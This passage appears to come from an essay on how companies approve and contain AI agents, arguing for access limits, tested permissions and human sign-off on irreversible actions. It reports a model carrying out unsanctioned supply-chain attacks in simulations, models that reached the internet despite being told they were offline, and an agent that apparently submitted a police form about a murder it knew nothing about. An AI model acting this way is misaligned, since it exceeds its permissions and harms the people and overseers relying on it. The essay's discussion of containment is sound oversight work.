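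Experience with an earlier version of a model may not help a company judge a new one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that this OpenAI model carried out such attacks more often than two of its predecessors. A company therefore has a practical reason to repeat its approval when the developer changes the model, much as Ibn Qudama required an archer to invoke God's name again when he changed arrows.

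Someone approving an agent therefore can't know what it will do, but they can know what it is able to reach. A company may have no idea how an agent will interpret "clean up", but it can know that the agent has no permission to delete anything on the server. AISI similarly concluded from its incident that containment should not rely on the model to limit itself.

Somebody also has to test those limits. In all four incidents that Anthropic found in its own search, the model had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. Anyone who relied on that limit when approving the tests was misinformed.

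Limits on access are less useful for an agent that needs the open web to do its job, because open web access lets it do almost anything a person can do online. There is a good case for requiring human approval before such an agent sends something it can't take back, such as a payment or a statement to the police. A tired user might still click "approve", but some of these decisions are easy. A reviewer could have refused the Philadelphia form knowing only that the model had no information about a murder.
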